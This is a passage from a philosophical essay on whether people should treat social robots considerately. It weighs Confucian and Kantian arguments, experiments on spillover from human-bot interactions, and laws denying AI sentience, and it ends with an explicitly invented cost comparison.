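She supports this by pointing out that it is wrong to mutilate a corpse, although it feels nothing, and to humiliate a child who is too young to understand. She is right that an act can be wrong even if its victim does not feel it. But the corpse used to be a person, and the child already has a mind and will one day understand. Neither example shows that something that never has a mind can be valuable in itself.

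The best reply is that "intrinsically valuable" can mean two things. It can mean that a thing has value because of its own nature, regardless of its connection with anyone, or that people value it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A widow may value her wedding ring in the second way. She would not exchange it for an identical ring, because her husband did not give her that one, and she is not mistaken about the ring in valuing it this way. An AIBO owner can value a particular robot in the same way, and the tags on the robots at the temple record both the owner's name and the dog's.

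Elder's words "in our lived experiences" suggest that she means something like this. If so, she is not recommending a false belief, but her conclusion is more modest than it sounds. The visitor has a reason to respect the robot because it matters to the woman, and he would have no such reason if it mattered to nobody. People can also value such things too highly. The widow would do so if she let her children go hungry rather than sell the ring, even if she knew that the ring had no feelings.

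### Robots as bearers of rites

The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim also draws on Confucian ritual, but he gives robots a larger part in it. He proposes that people treat robots as bearers of rites rather than rights, with obligations that come with their role, like those of a team member. He thinks talk of rights turns people and robots into adversaries. In basketball, a player who is open under the basket but doesn't get the ball complains that the point guard played badly, not that the guard violated her right to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly endangers the humanoid robot Atlas has let down the project. Kicking Atlas to test its balance may be acceptable, but kicking it for fun would be bad for the engineer's character.

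Kim and Elder agree that people can treat a robot wrongly without hurting it. Elder's argument requires only humans to take part in the ritual, as at a funeral, where the corpse does nothing. Kim's requires robots to take part too, and he admits that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to do so in Confucian rites. Saying that today's robots have obligations would therefore risk encouraging false beliefs about their minds. A proposal by Zhu and colleagues carries a similar risk. They argue that a good Confucian friend points out one's faults, so a robot teammate should rebuke people who give it unethical orders. Listeners may well take the rebuke as a sign that the robot disapproves.

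Kim expects future technology to supply the missing capacities, or something close enough. Even if robots never become conscious, he argues, people who show disrespect to machines made in their own image degrade themselves, and he notes that many Japanese people treat mountains as sacred without thinking them conscious. This second argument is much nearer to Elder's position, because a mountain has no obligations.

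Kim also discusses the "village goody man" of the *Analects*, whom Confucius calls a thief of virtue. Kim thinks this man's fault is that he falsely represents himself as having feelings. He rightly says that robots need not do this, but a robot that says "I missed you" does.

### Does Confucian sincerity rule out affection for robots?

Some Confucians view social robots much less favourably. In *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, Qiu and Cheng (2025) respond to Fang Xudong, who defended companion robots on the ground that they could display the traditional "wifely" virtues, such as obedience, without anyone oppressing a woman. Qiu and Cheng reply that early Confucians thought husbands should respect their wives, and that a robot cannot share the responsibilities of marriage or continue a family. These objections concern robot spouses and have little bearing on whether someone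 should be polite to a robotic seal.

Qiu and Cheng's argument from sincerity applies more widely. The Confucian ideal of *cheng*, or sincerity, requires people to act in accordance with their inner state and not to deceive themselves. Qiu and Cheng claim that people who become intimate with a robot believe that it returns their feelings while knowing that it is a machine running an algorithm. They conclude that such intimacy inevitably involves self-deception.

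Anyone who held both beliefs would be deceiving herself. But if Rodogno's comparison with fiction is right, someone can be fond of a robot without believing that it is fond of her. Her affection can also be sincere, as real as the grief of mourners who set out food for the dead.

Qiu and Cheng also object that "companion" is the wrong name for a machine with no consciousness, and that companies that sell such a machine as love or care are probably misleading their customers. Elder's suggestion that robots occupy cartoonish versions of roles answers this objection less well, because customers may not realise that the role is a cartoon. But Qiu and Cheng would accept robots as household helpers if they keep to routine chores and stay out of emotional decisions. A family could thank such a robot for washing the dishes while still describing it accurately as an appliance.

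## Does considerate treatment of robots improve how people treat one another?

Elder recommends courtesy to robots partly because she thinks it trains people to respond well to one another. If it does not, a family that thanks its dishwashing robot may be doing no harm, but much of the case for the practice disappears. The claim she needs, the carry-over premise, is this:

*Treating robots considerately leads people to treat one another better than they otherwise would, because habits formed towards robots carry over to people, either in the person who acts or in those who watch.*

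Any test of this premise must specify what "otherwise" means, because the woman could ignore her robot or swear at it instead of thanking it. Suppose that swearing at robots makes people ruder to one another, while ignoring robots has no effect. Then she has a reason not to swear at hers, but no reason to thank it rather than ignore it. Most arguments that people's treatment of robots carries over to other people concern cruelty, but Elder's argument also requires kindness to do some good.

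### Kant's dog and Darling's robots

Kant thought that only beings who can govern their own conduct by reason have moral status. Animals can feel but cannot reason in this way, so in his view we owe them nothing directly. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. In his lectures on ethics, he says the man damages his own humanity, because anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

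Kate Darling (2012) applies this reasoning to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*. She asks whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, like the laws against animal abuse. She argues that if people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, the same should be true of people who mistreat robotic companions.

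The philosopher Tobias Flattery sets out the argument in three steps in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. He uses "sentient-like" to describe robots that look and behave like beings that can feel.

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
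3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Flattery spends most of his paper defending step 1, the carry-over premise for cruelty. Some critics object that dogs suffer and robots do not. He replies that this difference is irrelevant, because the argument for sparing the dog was always based on what shooting it does to the man, not on the dog's suffering.

### Can people keep robots and humans apart?

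A better objection, from Sweeney (2022) in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, is that people think a dog yelps because it is in pain, but explicitly believe that a yelping robot is not. Someone who gets used to smashing robots is therefore not getting used to hurting things they believe can feel. Children who see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes do not conclude that they may hit people.

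Flattery argues that people's moral reactions depend much more on how a thing looks and behaves than on what they believe about it. In a 2015 Boston Dynamics video, an employee kicks Spot, a robot dog, whose legs scramble to keep it upright. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although they knew Spot was a machine. Flattery raises the concern that people who regularly override such reactions will weaken them, and that people need these reactions when dealing with one another because they cannot stop to deliberate every time.

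If he is right about the reactions, that supports Elder's argument. Courtesy to a robot could train a person's responses even when she knows the robot has no mind, so the training would not depend on a false belief.

But viewers' anger is evidence only that people react to robots, not that overriding the reaction weakens it. A surgeon learns not to flinch when she cuts into skin, and this does not make her more willing to stab anyone. She has learned where flinching is out of place, and a man who kicks robots may have learned that it is out of place with them too.

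Both sides compare robots with violent video games, whose players also know that nobody is getting hurt. Sweeney argues that politicians and journalists blamed such games for school shootings based on a correlation. She cites research finding that adolescents who play computer games tend to be closer to their families and have better mental health, and suggests that playing may help them develop. But this is also a correlation, and perhaps contented children have more time for games.

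Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution linking violent video games to more aggression and less empathy and helpfulness, as well as a study that found no such link. He accepts that nobody has established that the games cause real-world violence, and adds that no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave players the chance to assault someone. He also thinks robots may affect people more strongly than characters on a screen do, because robots have bodies.

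Sweeney grants that kicking a robot is much more like kicking a person than pressing buttons is. But she imagines a student who learns self-defence by fighting a robot and then faces a human opponent. The student would find the human quite different, with warm skin, sweat and blood, and would also have to overcome a strong reluctance to cause pain. This is plausible for violence, but people are much less reluctant to be curt. A man who snaps at his robot all day has little reluctance to overcome before he snaps at his wife. People's manners towards robots might therefore carry over to humans even if violence does not.

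### Does cruelty to robots reveal character or form it?

Darling supports her argument by citing laws in many US states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney replies that the link does not show that one causes the other. An aggressive man may hurt both his dog and his son because he is aggressive, and he might have hurt his son just as much if he had never owned a dog. Flattery concedes that research has not settled the direction of causation, but he thinks cruelty to animals probably entrenches whatever trait causes it, at least in some people.

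The evidence about robots has the same limitation. In an interview, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015), Darling says that giving the robot a name and a story in her hammer experiment had a huge effect on highly empathic people, who did not care much about it when it was just an object. The MIT Alumni Association quotes her as saying that researchers can therefore use a robot to measure human empathy. But the participants had this empathy before the experiment, and nothing in this result suggests that taking part made them more or less empathic.

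Elder mentions a *Slate* column by Rachel Withers, "I don't date men who yell at Alexa", which makes the same inference. Elder finds this policy eminently reasonable, partly because Alexa has a female persona, which gives abuse of it overtones of misogyny. Withers may well be right to take the yelling as a warning, but if it only reveals what a man is like, persuading him to be polite to Alexa would not make him a better boyfriend.

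Robots can also be a misleading test of character. In *kate darling on robot ethics*, Zuckerman (2013) reports that a woman told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling said yes. Her own experiment suggests a kinder answer, since even very empathic participants cared little about a robot with no name or story, and the woman may have been picturing a robot like that.

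To find out whether mistreating robots *forms* character, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to mistreat a robot and then observe how all the participants treat people. Flattery says he knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and notes that Darling has said the same.

### Could kindness to robots use up kindness owed to people?

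Even if the way people treat robots does affect how they treat one another, being considerate to robots might make them less considerate to people. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* distinguishes two possible effects, "practice" and "relief". Under practice, behaving in some way towards an AI system makes a person behave that way more often towards people, while under relief it makes her do so less often. Someone who insults a chatbot when she is angry might get into the habit of insulting people, or she might calm down and leave them alone. According to the paper, the evidence so far favours practice.

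Its examples concern anger, but the same distinction applies to kindness. If kindness works by relief, a woman who has been patient with her robot all day will have less patience left when her sister phones. Elder denies this, saying that altruistic feelings are "not a scarce resource" but dispositions that people extend through practice. She offers no evidence, though her claim fits some familiar cases, such as parents, who do not usually love their first child less after having a second.

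Joanna Bryson worries that people will divert care and limited resources to robots. Time and money are limited even if sympathy is not, and someone who spends every evening comforting a robot has less time for other people. Her objection is a good one in that case, but it hardly applies to saying thank you, which takes about a second.

### Experiments on carry-over

Several recent experiments, using software rather than robots with bodies, have tested whether dealing with a machine affects how people then treat a human. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people in total. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants thought they were working with a person called Alex. Everyone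 then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor, which read "Im bearly full!"

Participants who knew they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was 0.24 when participants thought Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they thought only the researchers would. These effects are small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one from the AI group would have given the lower rating about 57 percent of the time.

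Participants were also more demanding towards the AI than towards "Alex", by about half a standard deviation, and Tey and colleagues think this attitude spilled over into how they treated other people. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in politeness. People may therefore speak politely to a machine while still being demanding, and then be harder on the next person they meet, so polite words alone may not teach people to treat one another well. Alternatively, the AI may have made nobody harsher, and a few friendly minutes with "Alex" may have made the other group more generous. The experiments had no group that worked alone, so they cannot separate these explanations.

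*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a study of cooperation in 4,171 American adults. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They played ten rounds with a computer program, which the researchers described to some as a bot and to others as a human. The program always cooperated, always betrayed the participant, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move ("tit for tat"). Participants then played with a new, human partner.

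The table gives results from the first of two experiments, with 2,053 people. Participants were less likely to cooperate with the new partner where the odds ratio is below 1, and more likely where it is above 1. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| First partner | Compared with a partner who | Odds ratio for cooperating with the next person |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a bot | Was described as human | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.64) |
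| Played tit for tat | Chose at random | 3.11 (2.09 to 4.56) |
| Always cooperated | Chose at random | 1.86 (1.24 to 2.66) |

An odds ratio of 0.48 would lower a 60 percent chance of cooperating to about 42 percent. People whose first partner had always betrayed them began by cooperating about as often as those whose first partner had chosen at random, but cooperated less and less as the rounds went on.

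In this experiment, the new partner came from the same condition as the participant, so two people who had become less cooperative after playing with a bot could make each other even less cooperative. The second experiment paired people regardless of whom they had played before. Across the two experiments, Harrell and Traeger report that playing with a bot reduced later cooperation, as did playing with an uncooperative partner.

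The tit-for-tat result gives Elder some support. Harrell and Traeger found no significant sign that a partner's strategy mattered less when participants knew the partner was a bot. A machine may therefore affect how people treat one another even when they know it is a machine. But the researchers varied how the program treated participants, so they did not test the effect of participants treating the program considerately.

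The comparison between bots and supposed humans is more awkward for Elder. In both sets of experiments, the people who behaved better afterwards were those who falsely believed their partner was a person. An objector could say the benefit came from the kind of mistake she wants to avoid. This doesn't show that the mistake is necessary, because nobody asked participants to be considerate to a partner they knew was a program. To test her claim, researchers could tell all participants that their partner is a program, ask a randomly chosen half to treat it courteously, and then introduce them all to Taylor.

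### Saying "please" to Alexa

Parents have already tried to apply the idea that how we treat machines carries over to how we treat people. Many disliked hearing their children bark orders at voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and asked for "politeness modes". In 2018 Amazon introduced Magic Word, a feature that has Alexa respond with thanks or praise when a child says "please". Google offered a similar feature called Pretty Please.

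Amazon does not appear to have published any data on whether Magic Word, which has Alexa praise children for saying "please", made them more polite to people. To find out, a researcher would have to turn the feature on in some homes and off in others, then compare how the children ask their parents for things. Counting how often children say "please" to Alexa would not be enough, because a child may say it to Alexa for the praise and never say it to people.

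Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, which suggests that conversational techniques children practise with artificial agents do not carry over into their general conversations with people. This counts against the premise that treatment of robots affects treatment of people, at least in children, whom adults consider most impressionable. Manners may be different, because parents who want a child to say "please" to Alexa also want him to say it to his grandmother, and they remind him. But the child's politeness to people may then come mostly from the reminders rather than from practice with Alexa.

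If children do separate how they treat machines from how they treat people, Magic Word is less likely to improve their manners towards people, and barking orders at a machine is less likely to harm them. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes the effect of people's behaviour towards AI assistants on their real-life interactions as unclear, and the studies of adults and children, taken together, give little reason for a firmer conclusion.

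### What onlookers learn

The carry-over premise also applies to people who only watch others interact with robots. Elder takes this part from Xunzi, who thought that people's treatment of others influences those who see it. Olberding connects Xunzi's view with what psychologists call emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another. David Levy, who has written in favour of robot rights, fears that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it will come to think it is acceptable to treat people that way.

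Sweeney's laptop example partly answers Levy. A child will draw Levy's conclusion only if he puts robots and people in the same category. He is more likely to do that with a robot that has a face and cries out than with a laptop, so the effect depends largely on the robot's design. But a child who watches his father lose his temper and hit something may also learn from it how to handle anger, whether the object is a robot or a laptop.

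Studies of people who see a robot abused often measure how they feel about the robot. Flattery describes a 2009 study by Riek and colleagues in which people who watched videos of robots being treated harshly felt more empathy for humanlike robots than for mechanical-looking ones. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) uses physiological measurements, a survey and written reflections to examine how a robot's humanlike qualities affect people's protective responses to its abuse. To test whether considerate treatment of robots improves how people treat one another, a study would also have to record how onlookers treat other people afterwards, since someone can feel protective of a robot without becoming kinder to people.

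Seeing someone kick a robot may make indifferent onlookers a little more used to kicking, but it may make those who are appalled, as many viewers of the Spot video were, more determined to be gentle. The woman's grandchild sees her visitor kick the robot, but he also hears his grandmother tell the visitor to stop, and he may remember that better.

### From private manners to law

Sweeney mainly criticises the proposal to give robots legal or moral rights because of such indirect effects. She argues that laws limit people's freedom, which is a kind of harm, so legislators need good evidence before they pass one. Societies already allow boxing, which children can watch on television, and plenty of behaviour that many people find distasteful. A law protecting robots could also hold back useful ones, such as companions for people with dementia.

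Flattery considers a similar worry, that if governments banned everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly, they would have to ban a third drink and perhaps some stressful jobs. He replies that nearly every attempt to turn morality into law faces this difficulty, and that protection could be limited to the robots that most resemble people or animals. Existing property law would not provide this protection, because it lets an owner smash his own robot.

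Sweeney is right that the evidence is too weak to justify a ban, but people can disapprove of conduct without banning it. She remarks that a parent who taught a child to sacrifice teddy bears would break no law but would not be a good parent. Elder recommends manners, which would burden people much less than legislation if they turned out to be useless. Sweeney's doubts about whether the way people treat robots affects how they treat one another still apply to Elder's proposal, because that effect is the benefit Elder claims for manners.

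### A reason to make fewer such robots

Flattery argues that people who accept the Kantian argument should also accept a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance," though he thinks this will surprise them. The principle says that, other things being equal, designers should make robots look and act as little as possible like beings that can feel. If sentient-like robots are dangerous because people may mistreat them and become worse for it, protecting the robots is a roundabout solution. Manufacturers could avoid the danger by not making such robots, whereas Kant had to account for dogs, which already existed.

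Flattery's principle goes further than a rule against deceiving users. Margaret Boden and colleagues have proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Flattery thinks a clear panel exposing the circuits would meet that requirement. The panel would not satisfy his own principle, because people may flinch when the robot cries out even while they are looking at its wiring. For the same reason, correcting every false belief about robot minds would not remove the danger he sees. His principle allows robot vacuum cleaners, even though some owners treat them as pets, because the machines do little to prompt this and the owners are choosing to play along.

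Flattery allows other moral reasons to outweigh the principle. A robot might need an expressive face to do important work in health care, or might help some people improve their character when nothing else would. Elder could rely on the second exception. If kindness to robots makes people kinder to one another, then robots that invite kindness do some good, which designers would have to weigh against the harm done by people who kick them instead. There is not yet enough evidence to say which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter. Until there is, Flattery's principle would require a hospital to have a reason for buying a delivery robot that whimpers when bumped instead of a plain one.

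## Would denying robots moral consideration prevent the false beliefs, and at what cost?

A hospital that buys the plain delivery robot changes which machine people meet. Under premise 4 of the objection, people should instead deny moral consideration to the robots they already have. This is the right remedy only if denial prevents false beliefs about robot minds and does no more harm than it prevents. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI make the strongest cases for denial, although both are more interested in what companies build than in how people treat it.

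### Bryson's robot servants

The title of Bryson's (2010) chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, is harsher than its argument requires. By "slaves" she means "servants you own". In her view, a robot can be a servant without being a person, people may rightly own one, and it would be wrong to let anyone think it is a person.

Her main reason is that people have only so much time and attention for relationships. To judge an attachment to a robot, she would ask how much time and money it takes, what the owner gives up for it, and whether the exchange leaves anyone worse off. She mentions that Tamagotchi digital pets have distracted drivers and led to fatal accidents. She also worries that people will blame robots for the failures of those who make and run them. But she accepts that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks for some owners. Isolated old people are healthier when they have a dog, for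 example, and an emotional bond with a robot might sometimes help too.

Bryson thinks the main duty falls on the people who build robots. In a 2016 addition to her blog post *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, and that nobody should own a moral subject, so nobody should manufacture one. She concludes that builders should make robots to which their owners owe nothing. A robot's body should be easy to replace and its memories backed up elsewhere, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate to save a person rather than the robot.

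Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, adds that designers can stay agnostic about whether machines have conscious experiences, because they can avoid building motives that involve suffering. She says they have already done this, since none of today's AI systems suffers. But to leave suffering out, a designer needs some idea of what suffering in a machine would be, and that is partly a question about conscious experience. Her claim is safe enough for a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner, but it would be harder to defend for a robot that had learned to protect itself from damage in ways its designers did not plan.

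Bryson accepts everyday courtesy towards robots. In the 2010 chapter, she writes, "Our task is not to stop people from naming or petting their robots." Some people talk to their plants, but their neighbours and relatives know that plants don't understand and help them keep this in mind. In the later paper, she compares robots with fictional characters and plush toys, which people can care about while knowing that they are not moral subjects.

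Bryson therefore supports denial in one of its two meanings. She says that owners owe robots nothing and wants the public to understand this, but she would not ask the woman to stop thanking her robot. An objector who thinks people should refuse robots such courtesies needs a further argument.

### Suleyman on machines that seem conscious

Suleyman (2025) makes a similar case about software in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*. He imagines an AI system that is not conscious but imitates consciousness so well that its claims to be conscious sound just like a person's. The system would speak fluently and with apparent empathy, remember past conversations, describe its experiences, and seem to have its own motives and goals. Suleyman thinks developers could build one within two or three years of his essay, using methods that already existed or soon would.

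He fears that many people will then believe these systems are conscious and campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. He expects this to divide societies that already quarrel over rights, and to distract people from the welfare of humans and animals. He also criticises academics who study "model welfare", the idea that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. He calls this work "both premature, and frankly dangerous", partly because he thinks it will make delusions worse.

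Most of Suleyman's argument reverses the causal order in premise 1. He describes users who come to believe that a system is conscious because of how it talks, and then demand moral consideration for it, much as Lemoine did with LaMDA. Only his remark about model welfare fits premise 1, because there he claims that taking a machine's interests seriously strengthens the false belief. That could happen if, for example, a company announced that it was studying its chatbot's welfare and this persuaded users that the chatbot had interests, but Suleyman offers no evidence that it does.

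Suleyman's remedy follows from his view that such a system will exist only if someone deliberately builds it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Suleyman says that companies should build AI "that only ever presents itself as an AI" and does not claim to have feelings. This advice is for developers, and it does not require users to stop saying "please" to an AI.

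Suleyman's argument depends on whether AI is really conscious, though he calls that question a distraction for now because the illusion will affect society either way. If a machine could suffer, people who campaigned on its behalf would not be deluded, and their campaign might be a good one. He says there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in current systems and that there are strong arguments against it, but also that the science of detecting artificial consciousness is in its infancy. The arguments may well be right, but the lack of evidence would count for more if researchers had a good way to look for consciousness.

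### Laws that deny personhood or sentience

As of late June, at least nine US states had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, these measures stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

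Tennessee has probably joined them. Both chambers passed its bill, SB 837, by large majorities in April 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) says the bill excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

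Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that a Senate committee had approved it. The bill may have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI had stalled. The Regulatory Review also listed bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending at that time.

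Ohio's HB 469 would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them nonsentient, and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any "machine" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, so the bill could cover social robots as well as chatbots. It was still in a House committee in late August 2026, according to the legislature's page for *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act".

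Denying machines legal personhood is different from declaring them nonsentient. Companies are legal persons in American law, though nobody thinks they feel pain. A legislature can refuse to make robots legal persons, perhaps to keep their owners liable for damage, without taking any view about robot minds. But a law declaring AI systems nonsentient makes a factual claim, which could be false even if the law passes.

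A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that they close the question of AI personhood permanently. But until then, a court that saw good evidence that a machine could feel might have to disregard that evidence.

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Representative Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also mentioned public confusion about whether AI systems are sentient, and people who try to marry AI companions. A law might reduce this confusion if people heard about it and trusted legislators' judgment about AI. Researchers could test this by asking people in Tennessee and a neighbouring state what they think machines can feel, before and after such a law takes effect. Without a study like that, there is no reason to assume that a state law changes what people believe about robots.

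### What happens when people know it is a machine

Telling people directly that a robot has no feelings seems to affect their beliefs. The best evidence comes from the experiments by Wieringa and colleagues. Participants who read that the robot George had no emotional abilities rated its capacity for pain about one point lower on a seven-point scale than the other participants did.

This difference probably overstates the effect of a disclaimer, because the other participants had read a description that encouraged them to think George had feelings. A fairer test would compare a disclaimer with no information. The participants also only read about George, and a disclaimer may have less effect on people who are in the room with a whimpering robot.

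Darling's workshop with robotic dinosaurs suggests that correct beliefs do not always calm people's feelings. Elder notes that technically informed users also respond socially to robots. In the mid-1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and she was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical.

When her colleagues made these remarks, some may have been thinking of the robot the project hoped to produce, and others may have been repeating an idea from science fiction. But they almost certainly knew that a machine that does not work has no feelings. If people with that much knowledge still thought unplugging it was wrong, a warning label is unlikely to stop ordinary owners from feeling protective. Those feelings matter less if the aim is only to prevent false beliefs, since a protective feeling is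 not a belief.

Knowing that a partner is a machine can also change how people behave, sometimes for the worse. In experiments by Tey and colleagues and by Harrell and Traeger, people who believed their first partner was a machine were harsher or less cooperative towards the next person than people who believed their first partner was human. These results don't justify lying to people about machines, but they suggest that reminding people they are dealing with a mere machine could have side effects on how they treat one another.

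If premise 4 is advice about behaviour, none of these experiments tested the kind of denial it recommends. The researchers gave people information about a machine, but they did not ask owners to stop being considerate and then measure what the owners believed. The nearest evidence comes from Tanibe and colleagues, who found that people who imagined repairing a robot thought it slightly more capable of feeling pleasure. This suggests that withholding such help might prevent that small increase.

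The visitor won't thank the woman's robot because he doesn't want the children to get the wrong idea. But they will learn very little from his silence. They may think he is rude or dislikes the robot. If they ask him why and he says it can't feel anything, they will learn that from his explanation. The woman could tell them the same thing and go on thanking the robot.

### If a robot did have a mind

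Premise 2 says that the belief in a robot's mind is false. That is safe to assume about a robotic seal, but perhaps not about every future robot. If a future robot could feel, a visitor who told the children that it felt nothing would be giving them a false belief that could lead them to hurt it.

Danaher's ethical behaviourism is an account of how people should decide such cases. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, sets out the argument in three steps:

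1. If a robot behaves roughly like another entity that people widely agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave in this way.
3. It can therefore be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher allows that moral status may ultimately depend on consciousness, which he thinks people can only infer from behaviour. He imagines a man who discovers that his wife of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. She is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel of him to conclude that she no longer matters. Danaher also argues that anyone who accepts a dog's yelp as good evidence of pain, but rejects the same evidence from a robot, must explain the difference or reconsider their view of the dog.

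Danaher says people should test whether a robot's behaviour is consistent before drawing conclusions from it, so the view does not require them to believe every robot that cries. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg, and the next day you see him jumping up and down in the street, you have reason to think he was pretending. Similarly, a robot that whimpers when it falls but otherwise ignores the damage would fail the test.

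The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises the main objection. He argues that if programming explains a robot's behaviour, we have no good reason to think that the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that people also design living things, through selective breeding and perhaps soon through genetic engineering, and that a child whose parents chose her genes would matter as much as any other child.

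Danaher is right about the child, but his reply does not fully answer Hauskeller. The child's parents may have chosen her genes, but they did not program her to cry when she burns her hand, as engineers might program a robot. Danaher's reply works better for robots that learn their behaviour, since their makers may not have planned it. Even then, a robot that learned from recordings of people could have picked up their cries without having whatever makes people cry.

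Danaher could answer that he defines "behaviour" broadly enough to include brain activity, because scientists can observe it. Activity in a robot's circuits should then presumably count too, so investigators could find the rule that produces the cry and conclude that the robot is not much like a child. This reply makes ethical behaviourism more plausible but also brings it closer to the view Danaher rejects, that what goes on inside a robot matters.

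### Which mistake should people risk?

Several philosophers think that when people cannot tell whether a robot has a mind, they should err on the side of giving it moral consideration. Erica Neely, for example, argues that excluding a robot that deserves moral status would be much worse than including one that doesn't. People who defend this view sometimes point to the suffering of slaves and women in societies that denied them full moral status.

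In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, Danaher agrees that denying moral consideration to a robot with a mind could be catastrophic, but he thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the downsides of granting it to robots without minds. The time and care people give to such robots could go to people or animals instead.

Elder would reply that sympathy grows with use. Danaher considers the comparison with parents that makes this claim attractive. He has two children and would like to say that his capacity for love grew when the second arrived, but he admits that he can no longer give the first as much attention because his time is limited.

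He also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues of about 1,000 Americans, who placed family, strangers, animals and parts of nature at different distances from the centre of a circle of moral concern. About a third placed animals and nature ahead of marginalised groups of people. Participants expressed the same total concern whether they favoured nature or humans, which suggests that concern is limited. Danaher warns against making too much of this. The sample was not representative, nobody has yet shown how robust the finding is, and the study was not about robots. It also compared different people. To learn whether caring about robots makes someone care less about people, researchers would have to follow the same person over time.

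Danaher tentatively concludes that people should err on the side of excluding robots from the moral circle. He adds that it would be better still not to create robots whose status is in doubt, which is close to Bryson's position. Not building such robots would remove the risk of wronging one that has a mind. However, Danaher doubts that people will refrain from building them, and his advice does not help someone who already owns one.

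A more serious difficulty is that his argument concerns a high moral status, close to a human's, which would include a right to exist. He acknowledges that readers will probably find his case much less persuasive for a low status. A right to exist could be expensive to respect, since owners might have to keep obsolete robots running for decades. Saying good night to a robot requires almost no effort, so it takes very little away from anyone else.

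Danaher advises caution about robots' moral status, but he also thinks the benefits of accepting robots as friends marginally outweigh the risks, which include betrayal by the companies that control them. Many people are lonely and have room for more friends. He acknowledges that this view fits awkwardly with his advice on moral status, because a robot capable of friendship would probably raise doubts about whether it also deserves moral concern.

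### A comparison with invented numbers

Whether people should deny robots moral consideration depends on how these costs compare. Denial is justified only if

*share of people whose false belief it prevents × harm per false belief > benefits of the practice + expected cost of wronging a robot with a mind.*

The expected harm of denying a robot moral consideration is the chance that it has a mind multiplied by the harm denial would do to it if it does. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

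Suppose 1,000 owners thank their robots every night. An objector persuades them all to stop, and to accept that nothing they do to a robot matters for the robot's own sake. We can measure the results over a year in units that are each as bad as one bad day for one person.

- **False beliefs prevented:** Ten owners who would have come to believe that their robots can feel do not do so.
- **Harm per false belief:** Each of these beliefs would have caused five bad days on average. Most would have caused none, but one owner would have put off going into hospital.
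- **Benefits of the practice:** Thanking the robot was worth a tenth of a day to each owner, or 100 days in total.
- **Cost of wronging a mind:** There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that these robots have minds. If they do, denial costs each of them the equivalent of 100 bad days. For 1,000 robots, the expected cost is 1 day.

Denial then prevents 50 bad days and causes 101, so it is not justified. In the table, we change only the number of false beliefs that denial prevents.

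| Owners spared a false belief | Bad days prevented | Cost of denial in days | Does denial pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 101 | No |
| 20 | 100 | 101 | No |
| 21 | 105 | 101 | Yes |
| 40 | 200 | 101 | Yes |

The verdict changes between 20 and 21 misled owners, or at about 2 percent. On these figures, an objector would have a strong case if courtesy misled one owner in ten and almost no case if it misled one in a thousand. The experiments so far cannot distinguish between these two rates.

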